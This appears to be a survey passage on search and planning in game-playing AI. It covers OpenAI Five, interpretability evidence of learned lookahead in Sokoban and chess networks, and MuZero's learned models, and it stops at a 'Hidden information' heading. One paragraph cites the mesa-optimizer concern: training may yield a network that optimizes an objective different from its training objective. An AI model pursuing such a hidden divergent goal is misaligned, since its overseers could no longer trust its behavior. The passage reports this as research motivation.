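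In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), language models wrote complete programs that played StarCraft II without calling a model. Three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 44 of 48 games against the "Elite" built-in opponent. Three others won 33 of 48 at the highest difficulty, where the built-in opponent cheats. These are the study's best results, but they do not show that the programs could compete with AlphaStar, whose imitation-trained network won 96% of its games against the Elite opponent in one match-up before reinforcement learning began.

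### Whether scale replaced search

These results could mean that scale made search unnecessary. OpenAI Five beat the world champions without search, and Rerun was even stronger. Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run in parallel.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar made up for the lack of search with experience. PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, learned little from each game and could hardly reuse data. Rerun, a version of OpenAI Five trained from scratch, needed thousands of years of play, even though people had designed intermediate rewards for it.

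The total compute used by Go and Dota 2 programs does not show which of these readings is right. AlphaZero's Go training took as many as 2.5 trillion network evaluations, with up to 800 for each of about 3 billion moves. Rerun's 1.7 trillion steps took about 8.5 trillion evaluations, one per hero at each step. But the networks differ in size, and nobody knows how much training Go would need without search, or Dota 2 with it. The totals show only that AlphaZero used its computation to examine many continuations from relatively few positions, while Rerun used it to choose one action per hero in far more situations.

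Comparisons within a single game are more informative than comparisons between games. In Anthony and colleagues' Hex experiments, training with search outperformed a policy-gradient method when both used the same number of network evaluations.

Stratego provides a larger but less controlled comparison. DeepNash reached third place online without search. In 2026 Ataraxos, which searches, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) attributes much of its success to a second network that estimates the identities of hidden pieces, so the search can concentrate on plausible positions. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games against itself. According to Chip.pl's *Padł ostatni bastion. AI pokonało ludzkość w grze Stratego* (2026), this cost about $8,000 and the system needed a fraction of DeepNash's computing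 power. The two programs also differ in training methods, so search may account for only part of the improvement.

This evidence suggests that experience made up for the lack of search, at least in training. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent beat the best human players without searching during a match. But OpenAI never compared the same agent with and without search, so search might still have improved its play.

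## Whether networks learn to look ahead internally

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar ran no search program during a match, but their networks might have looked ahead internally while choosing a single action. A network's layers pass numbers called activations to one another, and some of these could represent future actions or states. A network that uses such activations to choose its current action has internal lookahead. If these agents' networks did this, the agents were more similar to Go programs than they appear from their designs.

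### What would count as evidence

The weakened hero in front of the creep might step back for either of two reasons. The network may have learned a rule, such as retreating when health is low and the woods are dark, because retreating worked in similar situations. Or it may represent a future in which an enemy comes out of the woods and kills the hero, and move the hero back to avoid that. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a chess network could similarly learn to play knight forks, which attack two pieces at once, purely from what they look like on the board.

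Good play alone cannot show whether a network looks ahead internally, so researchers have to examine its activations. The weakest evidence of lookahead is that researchers can decode future events from the activations. They usually do this with a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict something, such as where the agent will go, from the activations alone.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. If a researcher edits them to represent a different future and the agent acts accordingly, the network must be using that representation. The strongest evidence is an account of the algorithm by which the network's weights build a representation of the future, correct it and turn it into an action.

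Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several full or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. A network can therefore have a plan without having searched for it.

### Decoding OpenAI Five's next objectives

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict future events from the state of OpenAI Five's LSTM, the layer that carries its memory from step to step. These "hidden state decoders" predicted when a hero would destroy a tower or reach a certain part of the map, when the enemy would destroy a building, and how much reward would come from kills.

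For an event such as the fall of a tower, the decoder learned to predict a label that rises toward 1 as the event approaches:

y(t) = max( γ · y(t+1), x(t) )

Here x(t) is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. OpenAI Five's steps last 0.133 seconds, so the label is about 0.78 when the tower will fall in 30 seconds, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. Rewards can arrive repeatedly, so their label is a discounted sum, y(t) = γ · y(t+1) + x(t).

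The training data came in pieces of 34 seconds, so a tower that fell a minute later would usually fall outside the piece. Raiman and colleagues solved this the same way OpenAI trained its value function, by using the decoder's own prediction at the end of the piece in place of the missing outcome. Suppose the piece ends in 20 seconds and the tower falls 40 seconds after that. A good decoder predicts about 0.72 at the end of the piece. Discounting this over the 20 seconds gives 0.61, the same label the whole game would have given.

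Raiman and colleagues trained decoders for different versions of OpenAI Five and tested them on 1,000 self-play games. They measured recall, the share of events that a decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms. Predictions of the team's own objectives peaked after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until version 56,000, the last one tested. Decoders for later versions also made their first correct predictions earlier. The researchers conclude that OpenAI Five planned objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

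In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the predictions included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted that the team would attack a tower on the left side of the base. When an enemy hero came to defend it, the decoders stopped predicting the attack.

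These results show that the LSTM state contained information about the next minute or so of play, but not that the network chose its actions because of that information. A group of heroes that is healthy, close together and walking toward a tower will often destroy it, so a decoder may be able to predict the attack from facts about the present. Also, the same LSTM supplied both the policy and the value function, and destroying a tower brought a reward. Training therefore favored storing anything that helped predict the fall of a tower, even if only the value function used it.

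To test whether the prediction causes the action, a researcher could edit the LSTM state until the decoder predicts an attack on a different tower, then let the game continue and see where the heroes go. Raiman and colleagues report no such intervention, so their evidence meets only the weakest of the criteria.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is much better suited to such experiments. The player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner may make the level unsolvable. The whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance and there is no opponent.

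In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents to play Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. Their main network, DRC, is built from ConvLSTMs, which are LSTMs whose memory is a grid. Each square holds its own numbers, which the network updates using those of nearby squares. The best-known version has three such layers and runs through them three times before each action, making nine layers of computation. Each run is called a "tick".

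The researchers compared it with other networks on levels that none of them had seen in training.

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| Large feedforward network (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| I2A, which simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without the grid | 5% | 74% |

Guez and colleagues defined planning by an agent's behavior. They expected a planning agent to cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra thinking time. To test the effect of extra thinking time, they forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while their networks kept running. The DRC agents then did about 5% better on levels of medium difficulty, although they had received no new information. The plain LSTM did not improve.

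#### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of a DRC agent, because mechanisms other than planning might explain its behavior. For each square of the board, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another set predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe received only the 32 activations at a single square in one layer and had 160 weights, too few to solve a level by itself. The probes predicted far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the activations.

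When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate.

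Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To redirect the agent, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box. For comparison, they also intervened with vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

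| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so some of the effect may come from just disturbing the short route. But the trained probes did better in every layer, and their effect on the box's route in the third layer is particularly hard to explain unless the agent follows the plan.

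The levels in this test were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) instead intervened on standard difficult levels, changing the activations only as much as each edit required. Their box probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they used it to edit the activations, the direction of a push changed as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted any success.

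Many of the failures occurred where the new push would have trapped the box. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that editing only the current square also contributed to the failures, because the activations elsewhere still represented the old plan.

#### Walking in circles to gain time

The 2024 study also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. The circles appear to give the network time to improve its plan. When a circle began, the decoded plan was worse than at comparable moments in other games, and it improved faster during the circle than elsewhere.

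Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also replaced individual circles with the same number of idle steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps. Idle steps give the network just as many ticks as the circles did, but they would have been a poor substitute if the circles had served to move the agent to a better position.

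#### The circuit that builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the network's algorithm. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. Many channels stand for a direction. A high number in a "right" channel at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The researchers call these *path channels* and could read the plan from them without a probe.

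Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two to the right. The network's first layers detect the box and the target and activate path channels next to both. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend these activations. A kernel for the "right" channel passes activation to the next square to the right, where a box lands after a push in that direction. Other kernels extend the path backward from the target or connect a downward path to one that turns right, and after several ticks the pieces meet.

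If a piece of a path reaches a wall, the network puts negative numbers there. The same kernels carry the negative numbers back along the path and erase its last steps, so another route can replace them. When two directions are active at the same square, each reduces the other's activation until only the stronger one remains. Other channels pick out the next step of the plan at the agent's position and pass it to the part of the network that chooses the action.

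To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that different channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. The researchers also multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, which helped the network maintain longer paths. With this change, the agent solved a level on a 40×40 board, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

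The kernels contain part of a forward model, since they encode where a push moves a box and the negative numbers mark moves that walls block. The network learned this model through training on rewards, and the main parts of the circuit also appeared in four other separately trained networks. The account is incomplete, and 21 of the network's 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

Whether this is a search is less certain. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that it is not, because it found no place where the network stores a value for each plan. The 2025 study found that the strength of a path's activation works somewhat like a value, since the stronger of two competing paths wins. But it does not measure the reward a path would earn, because a longer path takes more steps and does not have a weaker activation. The shorter path usually wins because it connects the box to the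 target first. The network therefore compares alternatives, but by a much cruder method than the averaging in MCTS.

Several of these studies cite a safety concern as a motive. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) warns that training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer, called a "mesa-optimizer", and that its objective may differ from the training objective. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the Sokoban agent as a harmless example of this, because its path channels leave out the penalty for each step used in training.

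### Future moves in Leela's chess network

In chess, the best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with MCTS as AlphaZero does. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate vector of activations for each of the 64 squares and passes information between them. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it learned to imitate search results, which came from an earlier version of Leela.

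The researchers wanted positions that a simple rule would probably not solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both sides. If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about h4 when it selects the knight move.

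Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both positions, then reran it on the original, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If this made the winning move much less probable, that square held information Leela needed.

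Squares of future moves were unusually important. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, patching the one with the largest effect in each position reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

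One attention head, a component that transformers use to move information between positions, appears to carry this information from the third move back to the first. The head is in the twelfth layer and often connected the landing squares of the two moves, h4 and g6 in the example. When Jenner and colleagues set only this connection to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

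Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece, such as a knight or a rook. The researchers took the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and blocked them from passing on information from the square where it lands. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, which suggests that the network computes what the piece could do after it arrives.

A simple probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

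This evidence meets the second criterion but not the third, because nobody has explained the whole algorithm. The puzzles were also specially selected. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. In ordinary positions, the network may rely mostly on rules that need no lookahead.

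#### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The same head in the twelfth layer mattered for these moves too, which suggests that the network handles near and distant moves similarly. But the effect depended heavily on the pattern of the moves. Patching the fifth move's square made a large difference in some groups of puzzles and hardly any in others. Probes could still find some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit.

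Jenner and colleagues had followed a single line of play, but Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other, as one would expect if it represented both. Representing two lines is closer to search than predicting one, although the result does not show how the network compares them.

#### Solutions that the last layers discard

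Even when the network finds a winning line, it may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if its later layers had added nothing. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the final layer. Using selection criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

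The lookahead was still present in the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. About 46% ended in checkmate, and roughly half of those were mates in two.

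Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favor safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. They changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to avoiding the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Changing the activations in random directions helped much less.

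The late layers discard some winning sacrifices but improve play in general. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different depths, the full network had an Elo rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 for the version without the last layer.

The result complicates the second criterion. An intervention can show that a representation of the future affects a move's probability, but the network may still choose a different move for other reasons. MCTS usually corrects this mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the winning move received the most visits in 99.4% of them.

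### What "chess without search" means

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the best-known work on chess without search. Its network learned from Stockfish's evaluations and plays without using a search tree. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) credits the network with grandmaster-level strength, while Jenner and colleagues say only that neural networks are "arguably approaching" that level.

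Such ratings depend on how researchers obtain them. Jenner and colleagues report a rating above 2,600 for Leela's network on the chess site Lichess and consider it at least as strong as DeepMind's. Sandmann and colleagues obtained ratings between 2,099 and 2,306 on the same site, depending on the time limit, with a version that chose its first five moves partly at random. These ratings aren't directly comparable with official ones, because Lichess rates its players only against each other.

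The description "without search" also applies only to play. Stockfish searches to evaluate positions, so the training data contained the results of a very large number of searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* accordingly describes the DeepMind work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The word "amortized" in the DeepMind title refers to the same idea, since the planning is done in advance, for training, and its results are used in all later games. The network resembles the apprentice in Expert Iteration, except that its expert is a finished chess engine. Its strength is evidence that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but not that it could have become as strong without training on search results.

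The description also does not settle what happens inside the network. DeepMind's network has a similar design to Leela's, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also have learned to look ahead internally. Good moves alone cannot show whether a network does this. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* gives, as an example of long-term planning, a position in which its network, CF-240M, finds grandmaster Nigel Short's famous king walk. The network may represent the later steps of the walk, or it may have learned that a king belongs on such squares in such positions.

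The forgotten puzzles show that a strong network can still make tactical mistakes. Leela's network missed 11.4% of the general puzzle set, and some of the mates it failed to play were only two moves deep. When Sandmann and colleagues switched search back on, the engine solved more of the forgotten puzzles as they let it examine more positions. A player that uses only the network cannot spend more time on a difficult position.

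### Fixed and variable amounts of computation

A feedforward network passes each input through its layers once, so Leela's network uses the same 15 layers for every position, whether the best move is an obvious recapture or the start of a long combination. It can compute several lines in parallel because each layer processes all 64 squares at once. But if each step of a line depends on the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the network can compute. This may be one reason Cruz found so little information about the seventh move. AlphaGo Zero's network has the same kind of limit when it plays without search, but the full program can run more simulations.

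Walking in circles can help the Sokoban agent because its network is recurrent, so it can keep an unfinished plan in memory and continue working on it at the next step. The network normally uses nine layers of computation per action, so five idle steps add another 45.

Extra time helps only if the learned algorithm can use it. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit of idle steps began to decline after about 16. They also adapted the agent to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor on boards up to 15×15 but none on larger ones, however long it waited. A conventional search program would not have struggled with these, because a corridor offers almost no choices.

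Repeating layers is not always better than adding more. Guez and colleagues trained a version of DRC with nine different layers that ran once per action, instead of three layers that ran three times. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for the three-layer version. Both versions kept a memory between actions.

OpenAI Five's LSTM also carries information between steps, so it could in principle develop a plan over many steps. A Sokoban level stays the same while the agent walks in a circle, but in Dota 2 the enemy keeps moving, so the network would have to revise its plan as the situation changes.

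OpenAI trained the LSTM on only about two seconds of play at a time. This would also have made a slow planning process hard to learn, unless its early stages already improved the network's actions or value predictions. OpenAI Five may still have learned to look ahead over shorter periods, or to build longer plans from pieces that were useful on their own. The decoders cannot distinguish these possibilities from a learned rule that happens to produce predictable play.

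## Searching inside a learned model: MuZero and its successors

The Sokoban network learned part of a forward model without anyone building one in, and researchers had to analyze its weights to find it. In MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, the forward model is a separate part of the network, and an MCTS program calls it throughout the search. MuZero learns this model from experience, so programmers don't have to write a game's rules into the search.

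A learned model could remove two of the obstacles to search in Dota 2. The program would run a network instead of the slow game engine, and it could return to an earlier situation by looking up a stored vector instead of restoring a whole match. If a model of Dota 2 ran as fast as MuZero's model of Go, the program could run a search of 800 simulations between two consecutive OpenAI Five actions.

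### Three functions in place of the rules

Schrittwieser and colleagues divide MuZero's network into three functions:

s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The *representation function* h turns the observations so far into a latent state, s₀. In Go, it receives the last eight boards. In Atari games, it receives the last 32 screens, along with the last 32 actions because an action does not always have a visible effect.

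The *dynamics function* g is the forward model. It takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and the reward. The *prediction function* f, like AlphaZero's network, gives a value and a probability for each action. The subscript k is the number of imagined actions from the present, so s₃ represents the situation after three.

### One search, step by step

Suppose Black is to move in Go. MuZero applies h to the recent boards to get s₀, then applies f to s₀ to get move probabilities and a value. It uses the real game to rule out illegal moves.

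In the first simulation, MuZero picks a move, A, with nearly the same selection formula as AlphaZero. It then computes g(s₀, A) to get s₁, whereas AlphaZero would place the stone on a copy of the board and remove any captured stones. MuZero evaluates s₁ with f and stores the result, so later simulations that pass through A only have to look it up.

A later simulation follows A and considers White's replies. AlphaZero would use the rules to exclude illegal replies, but MuZero excludes no moves below the root, so its search could in principle place a stone on an occupied point. In practice, f quickly learns to give such moves very low probabilities because they never occur in the training games.

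If both players pass, AlphaZero stops and counts the score. MuZero has no test for the end of the game, so its search can continue past it. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value after the end.

| Point in the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Moves available now | Rules | Legal moves from the real game |
| Moves available deeper in the tree | Rules | All moves, weighted by f |
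| Position after a move | Rules | g |
| End of the game | Rules stop the search and give the result | No check, value from f |

Atari games also need a different backup step, because players score points during the game. Suppose a simulation takes two actions with predicted rewards of 10 and 0 and reaches a leaf with a value of 50. With MuZero's discount of 0.997, the return for the first action is 10 + 0.997 · 0 + 0.997² · 50 = 59.7.

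A large average value would outweigh the exploration bonus in the selection formula, so MuZero rescales each average using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. If these are 40 and 80, an average of 60 becomes 0.5. The programmers therefore do not have to specify how high the scores in each game can go.

### What MuZero still gets from the game

MuZero plays its training games in the real environment, which provides the observations, the rewards and the legal moves in the current position, and determines when a game is over. MuZero never uses the environment to find out what would happen after a move it has not played. It therefore needs only resettable access, which OpenAI had to Dota 2.

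The design of the inputs also reflects some knowledge of the rules. In chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave h the last 100 positions instead of eight so that MuZero could predict draws correctly. They also encoded moves differently for each board game.

### Training the model over five steps

MuZero trains on stored games. Suppose the training program picks the position before move 41 of a Go game. It applies h to that position, then applies g five times, using moves 41 to 45 as the players actually made them. This gives six latent states, s₀ to s₅, and f makes predictions from each one. The loss adds up the errors:

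l = Σ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + c · ||θ||², summed over k = 0 to K, with K = 5

Here u is the reward the game actually gave, and π is the distribution over moves MuZero's search produced at that point in the stored game. In board games, z is the final result, and DeepMind left out the reward term because no rewards arrive before the end. In Atari games, z is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after them, all discounted. As in AlphaZero, the last term keeps the weights small.

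The prediction from s₃, for example, has to match what the search recommended three moves later. If it does not, training adjusts f, the three applications of g and the original h together. This is how g learns what a capture does to later moves and results, even though no term in the loss compares s₃ with the latent state that h would compute from the real board three moves later.

### Value equivalence and what a model can leave out

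Many earlier learned models tried to predict the next screen, pixel by pixel. MuZero's model only has to satisfy a weaker condition called *value equivalence*. A sequence of actions must earn the same total reward in the model as in the real environment when both start from the same real situation. The Predictron, an earlier DeepMind system, used this idea to predict values without choosing actions. Value prediction networks added actions and a simple search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues consider them perhaps the closest forerunner of MuZero.

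Such a model can discard details that don't affect reward. Suppose a robot stands on one of three squares and earns a point for reaching the one on the right, while a lamp in the corner of the screen turns red or blue at random on every step. The game has six possible screens, but three latent states are enough to predict every reward and value exactly because the lamp never affects the reward, whereas a model that predicts pixels would also have to predict the lamp's color.

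The disadvantage is that the model depends on the reward. If the robot later earned points only when the lamp was blue, the three-state model would be useless for planning, even though the robot would still move as before. Oh considers reuse a major advantage of world models, because an agent can use the same model of the dynamics to plan for a new goal. A value-equivalent model lacks some of this advantage.

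In Atari games, MuZero's latent state is also much smaller than its input, with 9,216 numbers compared with about 1.18 million for the screens and past actions. In Go, the latent state has 92,416 numbers, 256 for each point on the board, which is more than enough to represent the whole position. Value equivalence allows the network to leave out information but does not require it to.

### Results in 2019

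MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go, it became slightly stronger than AlphaZero when both used 800 simulations per move, although it used a smaller network for each position in the tree, with 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may be storing useful computation in the latent states, so that each application of the dynamics function g deepens its analysis. AlphaZero's network analyzes each new board from scratch.

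DeepMind compared MuZero with the best model-free agents on 57 Atari games. Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. One version, MuZero Reanalyze, learned from much less play by rerunning the search on old positions with the latest network to produce fresh training targets.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Frames of play per game |
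|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, model-free | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| LASER, model-free | 431% | Not given | 200 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games, but it also failed completely in some, which can't be seen from these averages. It scored below the human tester in six games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to get past several dangers before earning any points, MuZero scored zero and R2D2 scored about 2,061.

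The loss may help explain this. If an agent never earns a reward in its training games, a model that predicts zero for every reward and value fits those games perfectly. Searching in that model gives no basis for preferring one action over another.

### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues then increased the trained programs' search time in Go from 0.1 seconds per move, the amount used in training, to 10 seconds, enough for roughly 80,000 simulations at the same speed. MuZero kept improving and matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. This is surprising because MuZero's model had been trained to predict only five moves ahead.

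The results were very different in Atari games, where MuZero's scores rose only slightly as the search grew to about 100 simulations per decision, then leveled off and even fell a little. MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per decision. It already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy's preferred action without searching.

The researchers suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari games than in Go. Atari games may also need less search. By the end of training, the policy had learned much of what the search could find, and few Atari positions depend on one precise line of play the way a ladder in Go does.

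The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In Go, the researchers could compare the learned model with the exact rules, but they made no such comparison in Atari games, which would have required running MuZero's search in the emulator. If longer searches had helped in the emulator, the learned model would have been the likely cause of the plateau. Tests that measure the model's accuracy directly provide better evidence.

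#### Ms. Pac-Man with and without search

DeepMind also tested how much MuZero's training method contributed. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the researchers kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's loss with Q-learning, the method behind R2D2. This version, which did not search, ended with about the same score as R2D2. It learned more slowly than MuZero, and its final score was far lower. In the main results, MuZero scored 243,401 points in this game and R2D2 scored 42,282.

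Schrittwieser and colleagues think the search gave better training targets than Q-learning, whose targets are noisy and biased. But the test changed the loss and removed the search at the same time, so it measures the combined effect of both changes. *Ms. Pac-Man* is also a favorable game for MuZero, whose lead over R2D2 there is among the largest in all 57 games.

Even a very small search helped in training. MuZero learned to play *Ms. Pac-Man* effectively with six simulations per decision, too few to try each of the game's eight possible actions once. Training with more simulations led to much higher scores.

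### Later versions of MuZero

#### Large numbers of actions

The original MuZero lists every action at every position in its tree. This is impossible if an action is, say, a set of angles for a robot's joints. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a limited number of actions from the policy and searches only those.

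A probable action is already more likely to be drawn, so also giving it a larger exploration bonus for its high probability would count the same advantage twice. The selection formula must correct for this. In the simplest case, the search replaces the policy's probability with the action's share of the draws, so an action drawn 8 times out of 20 gets 0.4.

In Go, Sampled MuZero came close to the strength of the full version by sampling 50 of the 362 possible moves. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, three samples from the console's 18 actions were nearly enough to match the full version, but two were too few. Each result comes from a single training run. Sampled MuZero also learned to control a simulated human body with 56 separate action values, which have too many combinations for any program to list and search.

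#### Chance

MuZero's dynamics function returns one next state for each action. This works for Go and Atari games, which are deterministic, but causes errors when chance is involved. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces these errors to how the model learns from the agent's own choices.

Suppose the Dota 2 hero can walk up to the woods, see whether an enemy is there, and then either attack the creep or retreat. As before, an enemy is there half the time, attacking is worth 0.4 if the woods are empty and −0.6 if they aren't, and retreating is worth 0. A sensible agent attacks only when the woods are empty, so walking up is worth 0.2 on average.

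In its training games, however, the agent attacked after walking up to the woods only when it had seen that they were empty, so every such attack earned 0.4. A deterministic model therefore learns that "walk up, then attack" is worth 0.4. If the hero could earn a guaranteed 0.3 elsewhere, the search would wrongly send it to the woods.

MuZero still did surprisingly well in the paper's tests involving chance, partly because its search does not rely entirely on such plans. The average for "walk up" includes the network's estimate of 0.2, which loses its influence only after many simulations. If the agent usually has to retreat, the policy also gives the attack a low probability, so the search explores it less.

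Stochastic MuZero, a later version, represents chance explicitly. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes the same kind of search in a related program. The agent's action first leads to an *afterstate*, the situation before the chance outcome is drawn. The model predicts the probability of each chance outcome, and a separate function computes the next state for the outcome drawn. In the example, the search would plan separately for empty and occupied woods and find the correct value of 0.2.

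Stochastic MuZero learns a set of codes for chance outcomes from experience, without being told what the outcomes are. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points in 2048, a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after every move. Other learning programs reached similar scores. Chance outcomes add branches to the search tree, so the search cannot go as deep with the same number of simulations.

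#### Little data

EfficientZero (2021) learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. Its main addition is a loss term that pulls the latent state predicted by g toward the one that h computes from the real next screen. This gives the model a training signal at every step, even when the agent scores no points, but it constrains the latent states more than value equivalence requires. EfficientZero V2 (2024) extended the method to continuous control by combining sampled actions with the Gumbel search described earlier.

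#### Longer steps

One call to MuZero's model advances the game by one action, so looking far ahead takes many simulations. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lets the search advance several actions at once. For each latent state, its network predicts the most likely sequence of actions and cuts it off before its probability falls to 0.5 or below. If each action has a probability of 0.8, the sequence contains three actions, because 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The dynamics function then computes the state after all three in a single call.

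On 26 Atari games, sequences of up to three actions raised the mean score from 923% to 1,054% of the human level. Sequences of up to six actions brought no further improvement, with a mean score of 1,026%. Even six actions would cover less than a second of Dota 2.

Other work changes the latent state but keeps the search mostly the same. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replaces MuZero's single latent state with a set of vectors for separate objects. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses the same kind of search in an agent that learns many tasks with one model.

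### Hidden information

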